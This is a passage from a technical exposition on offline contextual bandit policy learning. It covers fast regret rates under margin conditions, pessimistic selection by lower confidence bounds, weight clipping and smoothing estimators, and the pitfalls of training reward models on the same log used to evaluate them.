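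They cover that case with a model of the difference between the two actions' mean rewards. If the model's root mean squared error falls like $1/\sqrt n$, the regret again falls like $1/n$ up to logarithms. If the error falls more slowly, the regret still falls faster than $1/\sqrt n$ when the class nearly contains the best rule. In both versions the final policy may lie outside the class, which is how the algorithm avoids the problem in the example with articles A and B. There it could show each visitor the article that visitor prefers, which neither policy in the class does.

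### Linking variance to regret directly

The fast-rate argument uses the margin condition only to show that policies with low regret have low variance. Girard, Bibaut and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Best-in-Class Regret for Contextual Bandits*, assume this link directly. For every policy $\pi$ in the class and the best policy $\pi^*$ of that class, they require

$$\mathrm{Var}_{\pi}\!\left(\frac{\pi^*(a\mid x)}{\pi(a\mid x)}\right)\le C\,\big(V(\pi^*)-V(\pi)\big)^\beta$$

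for some $\beta$ between 0 and 1, with actions drawn from $\pi$. They call this a Hölderian error bound. It does not ask that the class contain the best rule overall.

The system learns as it runs, so each policy collects the data for the next. After every round, the algorithm picks the policy with the best pessimistic estimate, which combines a capped importance-weighted average with a penalty for variance. For classes described by finitely many parameters, the total regret over $T$ rounds is at most of order $\log^2T$ when $\beta=1$ and, up to logarithms, $T^{(1-\beta)/(2-\beta)}$ when $\beta<1$. The average regret per round is then at most of order $T^{-1/(2-\beta)}$, again up to logarithms.

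A lemma shows that the error bound holds with $\beta=\alpha/(1+\alpha)$ if the class contains the best rule, the margin condition holds with exponent $\alpha$, and every policy in the class gives the best action at least some fixed probability. Substituting this value gives an average regret of $T^{-(1+\alpha)/(2+\alpha)}$, the same rate derived above for a held-out log. For these classes, collecting the data adaptively worsens the rate by only logarithmic factors.

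Total regret grows faster with $T$ for larger policy classes. If covering the logarithms of the policies' probabilities to within $\varepsilon$ takes about $e^{1/\varepsilon}$ policies, and $\beta=1/2$, total regret is of order $T^{1/2}$. This improves to $T^{3/7}$ if the system always gives every action at least some fixed positive probability, because the weights are then bounded and need no cap.

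The proof peels by variance instead of disagreement, so each shell contains policies with similar measured variance on the log. The algorithm can compute this variance even though its own past choices shaped the data. Capping the weights introduces a bias, which Girard and colleagues bound by the true variance divided by one less than the cap. Near the best policy the variance is small, so the bias is too, and the cap can grow slowly. In a simulation where they controlled $\beta$, regret grew more slowly for larger $\beta$, in line with the theory.

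Under this condition, a policy with zero regret must have zero variance in the ratio, so it must be $\pi^*$ itself. Whitehouse and colleagues point out that the best policy must therefore be unique, and that the method requires randomized policies. The algorithm must also solve a difficult, generally non-convex optimization problem after every round, and it is an open question whether practical approximations keep the fast rate.

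### Policies for a shifted population

Mandal applies localization to a learner that guards against a change in the population of contexts. The goal is to find the two-action policy with the best worst-case performance over all populations within a stated distance of the one that produced the log. A direct estimate of worst-case performance has a bias of order $1/\sqrt n$, because the minimization also fits noise in the records. That bias would hide any faster rate, regardless of the margin.

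The remedy is to split the log again. The worst-case problem has an equivalent form with two auxiliary parameters for each policy. Mandal estimates these parameters on one part of the log and compares policies on another, which reduces the relevant bias to order $\log n/n$. The rest of the proof follows the argument above. The variance of the estimated difference from the best rule is bounded by disagreement plus a term of order $1/n$, up to logarithms, and peeling over shells that double in size covers all distances.

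For a class with $d$ smooth parameters, the regret is of order $(d\log n/n)^{(1+\alpha)/(2+\alpha)}$. Estimating both the rewards and the logging probabilities adds a term to the bound equal to the product of their error rates, which can dominate. The theorem assumes the margin condition with the best rule in the class, and two technical conditions on the worst-case problem. It applies only when the log is long enough, because the variance bound holds only for policies already near the best one.

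When the learner measures distance between populations with Kullback–Leibler divergence, the fast rate holds at any radius. For $\chi^2$ divergence, Mandal proves it only for small radii. For conditional value at risk, which measures performance on the worst-off fraction of contexts, the proof fails because the auxiliary problem lacks the necessary curvature, and nobody knows whether a fast rate is possible. In tests on simulated data modelled on a Californian welfare-to-work programme, that variant still did better than ordinary policy learning in both the training counties and the new ones.

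Other recent work uses margin conditions for different purposes. *Orthogonal Policy Learning with Ordinal Outcomes* (2026) studies rewards that are ordered categories. Its margin condition reduces the error from smoothing the objective, so the outcome model can be less accurate, but the sampling error still falls like $1/\sqrt n$. *Policy Learning with α-Expected Welfare* (2025) studies linear rules and tightens its large-sample regret bound by assuming a limit on how many contexts lie close to the boundary between the two actions.

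## Choosing the policy with the best lower bound

A bound over many policies gives each policy its own margin, and these margins can differ greatly. An analyst who picks the policy with the highest estimate ignores the margins, and so tends to pick a policy with a noisy estimate.

Suppose a page shows article A in half of its visits and article B in one of every thousand, and we log 10,000 visits. The true click rates are 5 percent for A and 3 percent for B. An analyst compares a policy that always shows A with one that always shows B and chooses the one with the higher importance-weighted estimate. The estimate for A has a standard error of 0.3 percentage points, so it is nearly always between 4 and 6 percent. Each click on B has a weight of 1,000, so it adds 10 percentage points to B's estimate. About 74 percent of logs contain no click on B, and the analyst correctly chooses A. In the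 other 26 percent, B's estimate is at least 10 percent, and the analyst chooses the worse article. If the page has ten articles like B, at least one of them gets a click in 95 percent of logs.

This is the selection problem described earlier. *Policy learning "without" overlap* (Jin, Ren and colleagues, 2022) identifies the error in the chosen policy's estimate as the hardest part of the regret to control.

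The remedy is to choose the policy with the highest lower confidence bound, an approach called pessimism. With known variances and a total failure probability of 0.05, Bernstein's inequality gives a width of 0.0095 for A and 0.31 for B. Article B is now chosen only if it gets at least four clicks, which happens in fewer than one log in 3,000. The drawback is that the rule would still choose A in more than 99 percent of logs if B's true click rate were 10 percent.

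### Regret of at most twice the width

Let $U(\pi)$ be a width such that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy's estimate is within $U(\pi)$ of its value. Let $\hat\pi$ maximize $\hat V(\pi)-U(\pi)$, and let $\pi_c$ be any policy in the class. Then

$$V(\hat\pi)\ge\hat V(\hat\pi)-U(\hat\pi)\ge\hat V(\pi_c)-U(\pi_c)\ge V(\pi_c)-2U(\pi_c).$$

The first and last steps use the confidence bound, and the middle one uses the choice of $\hat\pi$. The regret is therefore at most $2U(\pi_c)$. Choosing the policy with the highest estimate instead gives a bound of $U(\pi_c)+U(\hat\pi)$, where $\hat\pi$ could be the policy with the noisiest estimate in the class. When we choose by the lower bound, the log needs to cover only the comparison policy well.

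The proof holds for every comparison policy at once. Jin and colleagues point out that if the log barely covers the best policy but covers a nearly best one well, the regret is at most the nearly best policy's shortfall plus twice that policy's width.

The factor of 2 is slightly larger than necessary, because only the first step needs a bound that holds for all policies at once. The last step concerns one fixed policy, so it can use the smaller width without a union bound. With 1,000 policies in the running example, this reduces the factor from 2 to about 1.6.

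A stronger statement is available when the comparison policy is known, as with the system already in use. The analyst can estimate each candidate's advantage over $\pi_c$ with difference weights and include $\pi_c$ among the candidates. Its own advantage is exactly zero, with zero width, so the winner's lower bound is at least zero. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the chosen policy is no worse than $\pi_c$. For 1,000 policies in the running example, the width was $0.0352\sqrt\rho+0.0008$ at disagreement $\rho$. The regret relative to any candidate that disagrees with $\pi_c$ on 5 percent of contexts is then at most 0.017. (The candidates could also be versions of a language model that differ in how many answers they sample before keeping the one with the highest predicted reward.)

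### Sample variance penalization

A usable width has to come from the log. Maurer and Pontil proposed sample variance penalization, which uses their empirical Bernstein inequality to choose between options. For rewards between 0 and 1, it picks the option with the highest

$$\bar X-\lambda\sqrt{\hat v/n},$$

where $\hat v$ is the option's sample variance. The range term in the inequality is the same for every option, so it doesn't affect the choice. With $\lambda=\sqrt{18L}$, they prove that the regret relative to any fixed option with true variance $v$ is at most

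$$\sqrt{\frac{32\,v\,L}{n}}+\frac{22L}{n-1},\qquad L=\ln\frac{30N}{\delta},$$

where $N$ is the size of a cover of the class. If the best option has no variance, only the second term remains, and for a finite class it shrinks like $1/n$.

Their example, restated in terms of reward, has one option that always pays 1/2 and another that pays 1 with probability $1/2-\varepsilon$ and 0 otherwise. The penalized rule has regret of order $1/n$. Choosing the highest average can't guarantee regret below order $1/\sqrt n$, because for every $n$ there is a gap $\varepsilon$ of about that size at which the rule often picks the worse option. With 10,000 records and $\varepsilon=0.005$, it does so in about 16 percent of samples, while the penalized rule with $\lambda=2.5$ does so in about 0.02 percent.

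The rule does badly when the better option is the noisier one. If the random option has a mean reward of 0.51, the penalized rule with $\lambda=2.5$ needs about 16,000 records before it chooses that option half the time. The theorem's $\lambda$ is 11.3 for two options at $\delta=0.05$, which raises the requirement to about 320,000. Maurer and Pontil acknowledge this weakness but consider the situation somewhat unnatural. The situation is common with logged decisions, because a policy that improves on the old one may have to take actions that the old one rarely took, and the weights then make its estimate noisy.

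Maurer and Pontil tested the rule on 500 options with means spread evenly between 1/4 and 3/4 and standard deviations between 0 and 1/4. They used $\lambda=2.5$, samples of 10 to 500 records, and 10,000 randomly generated problems. The penalty reduced regret consistently, but the gain was small compared with the best option's loss of about 1/4.

### Clipped importance weights

Maurer and Pontil's inequality needs a limit on the range, which importance weights may not have. Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, impose one by replacing every weight above $M$ with $M$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, for every policy in the class and $n\ge16$,

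$$V(\pi)\ge\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\min(M,w_i)\,r_i-\sqrt{\frac{18\,\hat v\,L}{n}}-\frac{15ML}{n-1},\qquad L=\ln\frac{10N}{\delta},$$

where $\hat v$ is the sample variance of the clipped terms. As with the capping of Thomas and colleagues, this bound holds for non-negative rewards however large the true weights are. *Bayesian Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (2018) notes that the width is of order $1/n$ when $\hat v$ is small enough.

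Clipping increases the regret bound by the part of the comparison policy's reward that lies above the threshold $M$. Jin and colleagues warn that this bias may undermine the guarantee. If rewards are non-negative, the bias still depends only on the comparison policy, but it doesn't shrink as the log grows unless the analyst also raises $M$.

The sign of the rewards affects which policy is chosen. Suppose the log records complaints, and the analyst looks for the policy with the fewest weighted complaints. A policy that never takes the logged action looks perfect because its estimate is zero complaints with zero variance. Swaminathan and Joachims show that the analyst can prevent this by rescaling rewards so that the worst possible outcome counts as 0 and the best as 1. A policy without matching records then gets the lowest estimated reward.

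Adding a reward model can bring the problem back. If a policy matches no logged action, its doubly robust estimate is the model's average prediction, and the weighted residuals have zero sample variance. Only the range term then accounts for the log's lack of evidence about the policy, so a penalty that omits this term is unsafe.

Swaminathan and Joachims omit it in practice. Their algorithm maximizes the clipped average minus $\lambda\sqrt{\hat v/n}$, with $M$ and $\lambda$ chosen on validation data. If $M$ is too small, every weight is clipped to $M$ and all policies get the same estimate. If $\lambda$ is too large, a policy that avoids the logged actions scores best. As a rule of thumb, they suggest setting $M$ to the largest logging probability divided by the smallest. They report substantially better results than earlier methods on several multi-label classification problems.

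### Widths without uniform coverage

Jin and colleagues avoid clipping by building the width from the logging probabilities. For a deterministic policy, write $p_i=\mu(\pi(x_i)\mid x_i)$ for the probability that the logging policy would have taken the policy's action at record $i$, whatever action it did take. The width is $\beta S(\pi)$, where $S(\pi)$ is the largest of

$$\frac1n\sqrt{\sum_{i:\,a_i=\pi(x_i)}\frac1{p_i^2}},\qquad \frac1n\sqrt{\sum_i\frac1{p_i}},\qquad \frac1n\Big(\sum_i\frac1{p_i^3}\Big)^{1/4}.$$

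The first quantity uses only the records on which the policy matches the log. The second uses every record, so it stays large for a policy that needs rare actions, even if none of those actions appear in the log. The third is usually smaller and accounts for the randomness of the first.

With $K$ actions and a class of Natarajan dimension $d$, the bound holds for all policies together when

$$\beta\ge10\sqrt{2\big(d\ln(nK^2)+\ln(16/\delta)\big)}.$$

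The theorem requires known logging probabilities but no lower limit on them. If the best policy's actions always have logging probability at least $C$, the regret is at most of order $\sqrt{d/(Cn)}$, up to logarithms. Jin and colleagues prove that the worst-case expected regret of any method is at least $0.12\sqrt{d/(Cn)}$, so no method can improve on this rate.

The result also holds, with a larger $\beta$, for systems that learn while collecting the log. If the probability of the best policy's action at round $t$ falls no faster than $t^{-\gamma}$, the regret is of order $n^{-(1-\gamma)/2}$, up to logarithms. Earlier guarantees of this kind required every action's probability to meet such a condition, but here the other actions' probabilities can fall much faster.

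Jin and colleagues tested simplified penalties with a much smaller $\beta$. In one simulation with five actions, the log contained the best action 90 percent of the time and the second best 1 percent of the time. Choosing the highest estimate often missed the best action, while pessimism usually found it. When the log covered the second-best action well and the best action poorly, both methods missed the best action, but pessimism found the second best. With uniform logging, the two methods performed about equally.

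They also compared the methods on 33 classification data sets, which they turned into decision problems with logs from an adaptive system. Pessimism gave higher rewards on many of the data sets. The gains were largest when the floor on the logging probabilities fell like $n^{-0.5}$ or $n^{-0.8}$, and the methods performed similarly when it fell like $n^{-0.2}$.

### Betting on unbounded weights

The width of Jin and colleagues ignores the rewards, so it is just as wide for a policy with nearly constant rewards. Ryu, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Offline Contextual Bandits with Second-Order Bounds*, give a lower bound that adapts to the variance and needs no limit on the weights. It uses the betting approach described earlier, with a game suited to non-negative quantities. To test a candidate value $m$, the statistician puts a fraction $b$ of the current wealth on the next weighted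 reward $Y_i=w_ir_i$ and keeps the rest as cash. The wealth after $n$ records is

$$\prod_{i=1}^n\Big(1-b+b\,\frac{Y_i}{m}\Big),$$

which can't become negative however large $Y_i$ is. The best $b$ is unknown, so the method averages the wealth over all values of $b$ between 0 and 1. The lower bound is the smallest $m$ at which this average is at most $1/\delta$.

Choosing the policy with the highest such bound gives, with probability at least $1-2\delta$, a regret of at most

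$$\max\left\{\sqrt{\frac{48\,v\,F}{n}},\ \frac{12\,V(\pi^*)\,F}{n}\right\},\qquad F=\ln\frac{M^2\sqrt{3.14\,(n+1)}}{\delta^2},$$

for $M$ policies, where $v$ is the variance of the best policy's weighted reward. Earlier bounds for unbounded weights used the mean square instead. The difference is small when weights are large, but it matters near the logging policy. If every weight is 1, a success rate of 90 percent makes the mean square ten times the variance.

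The large constant in this guarantee doesn't affect which policy is chosen, whereas in the methods of Maurer and Pontil and of Jin and colleagues, the proven constants multiply the penalty itself. With 100,000 records, weights of 10 and a success rate of 90 percent, this guarantee's formula gives 0.23 for a single policy at a total failure probability of 0.05, but a second-order approximation to the wealth puts the actual distance between the estimate and the lower bound near 0.04.

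Ryu and colleagues used the bound to choose among 48 policies that six learning methods produced on each of three data sets. They compared it with an empirical Bernstein bound and with logarithmic smoothing, which takes logarithms of the weighted rewards. With 1 percent of the training data from one set of handwritten digits, the policy chosen with the betting bound had 44 percent lower loss than an unpenalized one, compared with 41 and 35 percent for the other two methods. Across nine combinations of data set and size, the betting bound was the best or statistically indistinguishable from the best.

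### Smoothing and freezing

The betting bound is awkward to maximize over a large class. For training a policy, Ryu and colleagues instead maximize

$$\frac1{\beta n}\sum_{i=1}^n\phi(\beta Y_i),$$

where $\phi$ reduces the influence of large weighted rewards and $\beta$ is a tuning parameter. Logarithmic smoothing uses $\phi(x)=\ln(1+x)$. Freezing uses the same function up to $x=1$ and then drops to zero, which in effect discards the record.

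These objectives are pessimistic without an explicit penalty. Whenever $\phi(x)\le\ln(1+x)$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\phi(\beta Y)}\big]\le1+\beta V(\pi)\le e^{\beta V(\pi)} .$$

Markov's inequality and a union bound then show that no policy's score exceeds its value by more than $\ln(M/\delta)/(\beta n)$. This margin is the same for all policies, so the one with the highest score also has the highest lower bound. A second condition keeps $\phi$ from being too small, and gives a regret of at most

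$$\beta\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{Y^2}{c_1+c_2\beta Y}\right]+\frac{2\ln(M/\delta)}{\beta n},$$

where $Y$ is the best policy's weighted reward. Both constants are 1 for logarithmic smoothing and 1/2 for freezing. Freezing therefore has the larger first term, but the full bound also subtracts a quantity that is larger for freezing. In the experiments, adding freezing to logarithmic smoothing consistently helped when data were scarce.

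Behnamnia, Aminian and colleagues (2025), in *Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning*, transform the whole average instead of each term:

$$\hat V_{\mathrm{LSE}}(\pi)=-\frac1\lambda\ln\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^ne^{-\lambda Y_i}\Big),\qquad\lambda>0 .$$

This is never above the ordinary average. For small $\lambda$ it is close to $\bar Y-\tfrac\lambda2\hat v$, so it acts like a variance penalty.

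Each method treats a rare click differently. In the opening example, a click on article B has a weight of 1,000. With both tuning parameters set to 0.01, one such click among 10,000 records raises B's estimate as follows:

| Estimate | Increase from one click on B |
|---|---|
| Importance weighting | 10 percentage points |
| Logarithmic smoothing | 2.4 |
| Log-sum-exponential | 1.0 |
| Freezing | 0 |

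Article A's estimate stays near 5 percent under all four, so a single click on B makes it win only under plain importance weighting.

Behnamnia and colleagues allow the weighted reward to have infinite variance. If the mean of its $(1+\epsilon)$-th power is bounded for some $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1, the regret is of order $n^{-\epsilon/(1+\epsilon)}$, which is the usual $1/\sqrt n$ at $\epsilon=1$ and $n^{-1/3}$ at $\epsilon=1/2$. They illustrate the estimator on a heavy-tailed distribution with a mean of 1 and infinite variance. With 10,000 draws and $\lambda=0.1$, its mean squared error was 0.053, compared with 0.838 for the ordinary average. But the estimate was too low by about 0.16 at every sample size, because $\lambda$ stayed fixed.

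### PAC-Bayesian widths

A union bound over $M$ policies puts the same $\ln M$ term in every policy's bound. With a PAC-Bayesian bound, the analyst can favour some policies by choosing a prior distribution over the class in advance. The analyst then uses the log to choose a second distribution and draws a policy from it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions replaces $\ln M$. If the prior is uniform over $M$ policies and the second distribution puts all its probability on one of them, the divergence is exactly $\ln M$.

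*Unified PAC-Bayesian Study of Pessimism for Offline Policy Learning* (Aouali, Brunel and colleagues, 2024) proves one such bound for many ways of reducing the weights. For an action that the logging policy takes with probability 0.001 and the new policy always takes, the plain weight is 1,000. Replacing logging probabilities below 0.01 with 0.01 reduces the weight to 100, adding 0.01 to the logging probability instead gives 91, and using the square root of the original logging probability gives 32. The bound doesn't cover self-normalized weights, which are divided by the sum of all the weights, because each weight then depends on every record.

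Their bound limits both overestimates and underestimates, and they explain why limiting overestimates alone is not enough. When rewards are non-negative, zero is a valid lower bound on the value of every policy, but it gives no reason to prefer one policy to another. The factor-of-two proof also requires that the estimate not be far below the comparison policy's true value.

Earlier studies had paired each kind of weight with its own penalty, so it was unclear whether the we weights or the penalty produced an improvement. Aouali and colleagues used the same penalty for every kind of weight and found that standard ways of reducing the weights performed well. They also note that many practical methods keep only one term of a proven bound, dropping others such as the term for the size of the policy class, and often lose the guarantee.

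### When the penalty is too large

Those terms are worth dropping because they can make the bound too wide to be useful. The linear rule on five features from the previous section has dimension 6. With the running example's 100,000 records and ten uniformly logged actions, $S(\pi)$ is 0.01 for every policy, and the theorem of Jin and colleagues requires a $\beta$ of about 143. The width is then 1.43, although values lie between 0 and 1. Twice the width falls below 1 only after about 930,000 records. In their experiments, Jin and colleagues never set $\beta$ above 15, and they used cross-validation to choose it for the real data sets.

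Even these smaller penalties sometimes led to a worse choice of policy. In a simulation where every action alternated between good and poor coverage, using a small $\beta$ worked better than choosing the policy with the highest estimate, but using a large $\beta$ could work worse. When the log rarely contained the best actions, both methods performed poorly.

Liu (2026) reports a clearer case in *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions*. The paper considers sequences of decisions with an effective length of $H$ steps, where the objective is reward minus the divergence from a reference policy multiplied by a temperature. Liu compared two pessimistic estimators with a plug-in estimator, which fits a model to the data and uses the best policy for that model without any penalty. With four million records per data set, a temperature of $8H$, and $H$ ranging from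 8 to 64, the plug-in estimator lost less than both pessimistic ones. The pessimistic estimators' loss grew roughly like $H^3$ with a penalty based on the range, and like $H^{2.2}$ with one based on the variance.

Liu concludes from this only that the simulated family provides no evidence about whether pessimism is necessary, which remains unknown at high temperatures. The proven bounds were also too loose to be informative. At the simulated sample sizes, they exceeded the loss from returning the reference policy, in one case by a factor of at least 34,000.

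The simulation is consistent with the theory, because a regret guarantee concerns the worst case. An unpenalized estimator can do better on many problems and still fail badly on others. Liu constructs such a failure at low temperatures. One main action makes up half of the data and succeeds three quarters of the time. The other half is spread over so many rare actions that each appears about once, and these succeed half of the time. Some of them succeed on their only trial, so the plug-in estimator sets their estimated success rate to 1 and gives them at least half of the probability. If the number of rare actions grows with the log, the estimator's expected loss is at least about 9 percent of the largest possible total reward, however long the log is. In a simulation with $H=20$, its average loss was at least 5.4. A pessimistic estimator lost at most 0.05 with 20,000 or more records, although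 Liu's theorems do not cover the penalty it used.

Liu cites a 2021 result by Xiao and colleagues that, for problems without contexts, choosing the highest estimate has the same worst-case regret rate over all possible problems as choosing the highest lower bound. Choosing the highest lower bound is provably better only when the comparison is limited to problems where the log covers a good policy well.

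Penalized objectives can also be hard to maximize. Jin and colleagues repeatedly replace theirs with a simpler approximation and search for the best decision tree. Aouali (2026), in *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces*, argues that optimization is the main obstacle when there are very many actions. On data sets with up to a million actions, more sophisticated estimators consistently did worse than objectives that were easier to optimize. If the search stops $\eta$ short of the highest lower bound, the regret bound grows only by $\eta$, to $2U(\pi_c)+\eta$, and the lower bound on the value of the policy it found is still valid.

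## A reward model trained on the same log

Every bound so far assumes that the reward model $\hat r$ was not trained on the records used to measure its error. When rewards are scarce, an analyst may want to train the model on the whole log instead of setting records aside, but the estimated error $\hat e$ computed on that same log can then be worthless.

### A model that memorizes

Suppose the log for the ten-article page has 100,000 records, with articles chosen uniformly at random, and no two visitors have the same profile. Article B has a true click rate of 3 percent, and the other nine have 5 percent. For each logged pair of visitor and article, the model returns the recorded outcome. For every other pair, it predicts 6 percent for B and 2 percent for the rest. The chosen policy shows the article with the highest prediction, so it shows B to every new visitor. The comparison policy always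 shows article A, so the true regret is 0.02.

Every residual on the log is zero, so $\hat e=0$. The measured variance is also zero, so only the range term of the empirical Bernstein inequality remains. Because the chosen policy follows the highest prediction, the analyst drops the predicted gap and concludes with 95 percent confidence that the regret is at most 0.0017. On fresh records, $\hat e$ would average 0.06, since A does three points better than predicted and B three points worse.

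A much simpler model can fail too. Suppose the page distinguishes only 100 kinds of visitor, and all ten articles have a true click rate of 5 percent. For each kind of visitor and each article, the model predicts the average click rate among the 100 or so matching records. The residuals in each group sum to zero and the difference weight is constant within a group, so $\hat e$ is exactly zero for any two policies that depend only on the kind of visitor. But the highest of the ten averages for a kind of visitor is typically about 8.6 percent. A policy that picks the article with the highest average therefore seems to beat "always A" by about 3.6 percentage points, although its true advantage is zero.

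### The step that fails

The proof that $\hat e$ is unbiased relied on

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r_i-\hat r(x_i,a_i)\,\big|\,x_i,a_i,\hat r\big]=r^*(x_i,a_i)-\hat r(x_i,a_i).$$

This holds when knowing $\hat r$ reveals nothing more about $r_i$. The memorizing model reveals $r_i$ completely, so the left-hand side is zero whatever $r^*$ is. Conditioning on $\hat r$ also makes the records dependent, so Bernstein's inequality no longer applies. With the group averages, for example, the other residuals in a group determine the last one.

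Dudík and colleagues condition on $\hat r$, treating it as fixed, so they have to assume that it is independent of the evaluation log. They make a weaker assumption about the estimated logging probabilities. The estimate for each record may use earlier records, but not that record or later ones.

### Splitting and cross-fitting

The simplest remedy is to train the model on half of the log and compute $\hat e$ on the other half. This multiplies the main term of the margin by $\sqrt2$ and the range term by 2. In the running example, the one-sided margin for the estimated error rises from 0.0025 to 0.0037. If the model can learn from few records, training on a smaller share of the log increases the margin less. Training on a tenth of the log gives a margin of 0.0027, provided the mean squared residual stays at 0.09.

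Cross-fitting uses every record for both purposes, but never for both at once. The analyst divides the log at random into $K$ folds $I_1,\dots,I_K$, trains a model $\hat r^{(k)}$ on everything outside fold $k$, and computes

$$\hat e_{\mathrm{CF}}=\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^K\sum_{i\in I_k}d(x_i,a_i)\big(r_i-\hat r^{(k)}(x_i,a_i)\big).$$

Given the other folds, $\hat r^{(k)}$ is fixed, so Bernstein's inequality applies within each fold. Giving each of $K$ equal folds a failure probability of $\delta/K$ and averaging the bounds yields a margin of

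$$\sqrt{\frac{2vK\ln(K/\delta)}{n}}+\frac{cK\ln(K/\delta)}{3n}.$$

This is 0.0041 for two folds and 0.0080 for five, so it is worse than a single split. The union bound allows for every fold erring in the same direction, although the folds' errors usually partly cancel.

The case for cross-fitting comes mainly from large-sample theory. Kallus, Mao and colleagues (2022), in *Doubly Robust Distributionally Robust Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning*, summarize the standard result that the cross-fitted doubly robust estimate reaches the lowest possible variance as the log grows, even when the reward model and the estimated logging probabilities converge slowly. A normal approximation using all 100,000 records would give a margin of about 0.0016, but with no guarantee that the margin holds at that sample size.

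Cross-fitting also complicates the shortcut of dropping the predicted gap. A policy that chooses the action with the highest prediction under one model may not do so under the other $K-1$, so the analyst has to measure the gap and allow for its error.

### Updating the model from earlier records

A third approach keeps the records in a fixed order and predicts record $i$ with a model $\hat r_i$ trained only on records 1 to $i-1$. Let $g_i$ be the gap that this model predicts, and let

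$$Z_i=g_i(x_i)+d(x_i,a_i)\big(r_i-\hat r_i(x_i,a_i)\big).$$

Given the earlier records, $\hat r_i$ is fixed and the expected value of $Z_i$ equals the regret. Because the regret stays the same even as the model changes from record to record, Freedman's inequality applies to all $n$ records without dividing the failure probability. Jin and colleagues allow such models when the logging policy adapts.

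In the running example the two-sided margin is again 0.0035, the same as for a single sum with a model fixed in advance. The early models are poor, but they widen the margin only slightly. If every action succeeds 90 percent of the time and the first 1,000 predictions are all zero, the margin grows by less than 3 percent. The analyst can also refit the model every few thousand records instead of after each one. The order of the records must not depend on the rewards, and trying several orders and reporting the best result would require a union bound.

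### A bound over all reward models

It is also possible to train on the whole log and pay for the choice of model, just as earlier bounds paid for the choice of policy. Ishikawa and Tamano (2026), in *PAC-Bayesian Reward-Certified Outcome Weighted Learning*, learn a reward model and a two-action policy together on one sample. Their doubly robust score is unbiased for every fixed pair of model and policy, so a PAC-Bayesian bound can cover all pairs at once. If every logging probability is at least $\varepsilon$, the margin at the best value of the bound's tuning parameter is

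$$\Big(\frac2\varepsilon-1\Big)\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where KL is the divergence of the learned distribution from a prior fixed in advance.

Memorizing the log increases the divergence, which widens the margin. Suppose that under the prior, each prediction of click or no click is a fair coin toss. A model that matches 100,000 logged outcomes then has a divergence of $100{,}000\ln2\approx69{,}000$. With $\varepsilon=1/2$, the margin is about 1.8, which is wider than the whole range of possible values, 0 to 1.

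### A policy trained on every fold

Cross-fitting the reward model does not stop the estimate from being too high when the policy was chosen using all the folds. In the example of the page with 100 kinds of visitor, suppose the policy shows each kind the article with the highest average click rate over the whole log. In fold $k$, the weighted residuals in effect replace the model's prediction with the chosen articles' average click rate in that fold. Averaging over the folds gives the full-log figure of about 8.6 percent again, although the policy's true click rate is 5 percent. Each residual now uses a model trained without that fold, but the policy's choices, and therefore the difference weights, still depend on the same rewards.

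Training the policy on separate data removes the problem, and so does using a bound that covers every policy in the class. With a reward model fixed in advance, covering all $10^{100}$ policies on this page raises the one-sided margin from about 0.007 to 0.079, which exceeds the false gain of 0.036. Kallus and colleagues note that published regret guarantees for policies that maximize a cross-fitted estimate depend on bounds of this kind.

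Alternatively, the analyst can train $K$ policies, each without one fold, and test each on the fold it has not seen. The average result estimates the average value of those $K$ policies, not the value of the policy trained on the whole log. For the result to apply to the deployed system, the operator can pick one of the $K$ policies uniformly at random for each visitor, because the value of this mixture is exactly the average of their values.

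Jia, Imai and Li (2024), in *The Cram Method for Efficient Simultaneous Learning and Evaluation*, evaluate the final policy itself. They divide the log into batches, retrain the policy after each one, and use the remaining batches to estimate how much that update changed the policy's value. The sum of these changes estimates the final policy's advantage over the baseline. Early updates, which tend to be large, are evaluated on the most data. Later policies agree with each other on most contexts, so the differences in their value are less noisy and can be estimated from fewer records.

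No data remain to test the last update. The method therefore works only if the policy stabilizes as batches accumulate, and its confidence intervals are valid only in the large-sample limit. Across 77 simulated settings, the standard error was more than 40 percent lower than with an 80–20 train-test split, roughly the reduction from tripling the test set. The learned policies were also better, because they were trained on all the records.

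Jia and colleagues also analysed a trial of oestrogen treatment in 502 men with advanced prostate cancer. They estimated how many months of survival a learned treatment rule would add compared with giving everyone a placebo. The cram method gave 7.8 months with a standard error of 4.4, and an 80–20 split gave 3.9 with a standard error of 6.7. Only the cram method's 90 percent interval, from 0.5 to 15.0 months, excluded zero. The two methods learned different rules, so they estimated different quantities.

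### Using one held-out log many times

A log that was independent of the first policy tested on it may not be independent of the second. Suppose an analyst tests a policy, revises it based on the result and tests again on the same log, for 20 rounds. A union bound over 20 policies would suffice if the analyst had chosen them all beforehand. But when each policy depends on earlier results, the 20 policies are one path through a tree of all the policies that different results could have led to, and the bound has to cover the whole tree.

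The size of the tree depends on how much each answer reveals. The table gives the one-sided margin for the estimated error in the running example, where the margin for a single policy is 0.0025 and the regret cannot exceed 0.05.

| Feedback between rounds | Policies to cover | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 0.0037 |
| Pass or fail | about 1 million | 0.0066 |
| An estimate with 1,000 possible values | about $10^{57}$ | 0.024 |

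If the analyst stops as soon as a policy passes, a bound over 20 policies is again enough, because another round happens only if every earlier one failed. But if the analyst can look at the individual records, only a bound over the entire policy class is safe.

### High-confidence policy improvement

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, avoid the problem by testing once. They use a fifth of the data to choose one candidate policy and the other four fifths to compute a lower bound on its value. The algorithm returns the candidate if the bound exceeds a required level, and otherwise reports that it found no solution.

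For each policy, the algorithm uses the training data to predict the lower bound that the larger test set would give. Its candidate is the policy with the highest estimated value among those predicted to pass the test. With little data, this tends to select a policy that does very well on the training data but fails the test. To avoid this, the algorithm considers only mixtures of the initial policy and a new one, and chooses the mixing proportion by cross-validation. In the mountain car problem, this reduced the data needed for a guaranteed improvement from 900 runs to 400.

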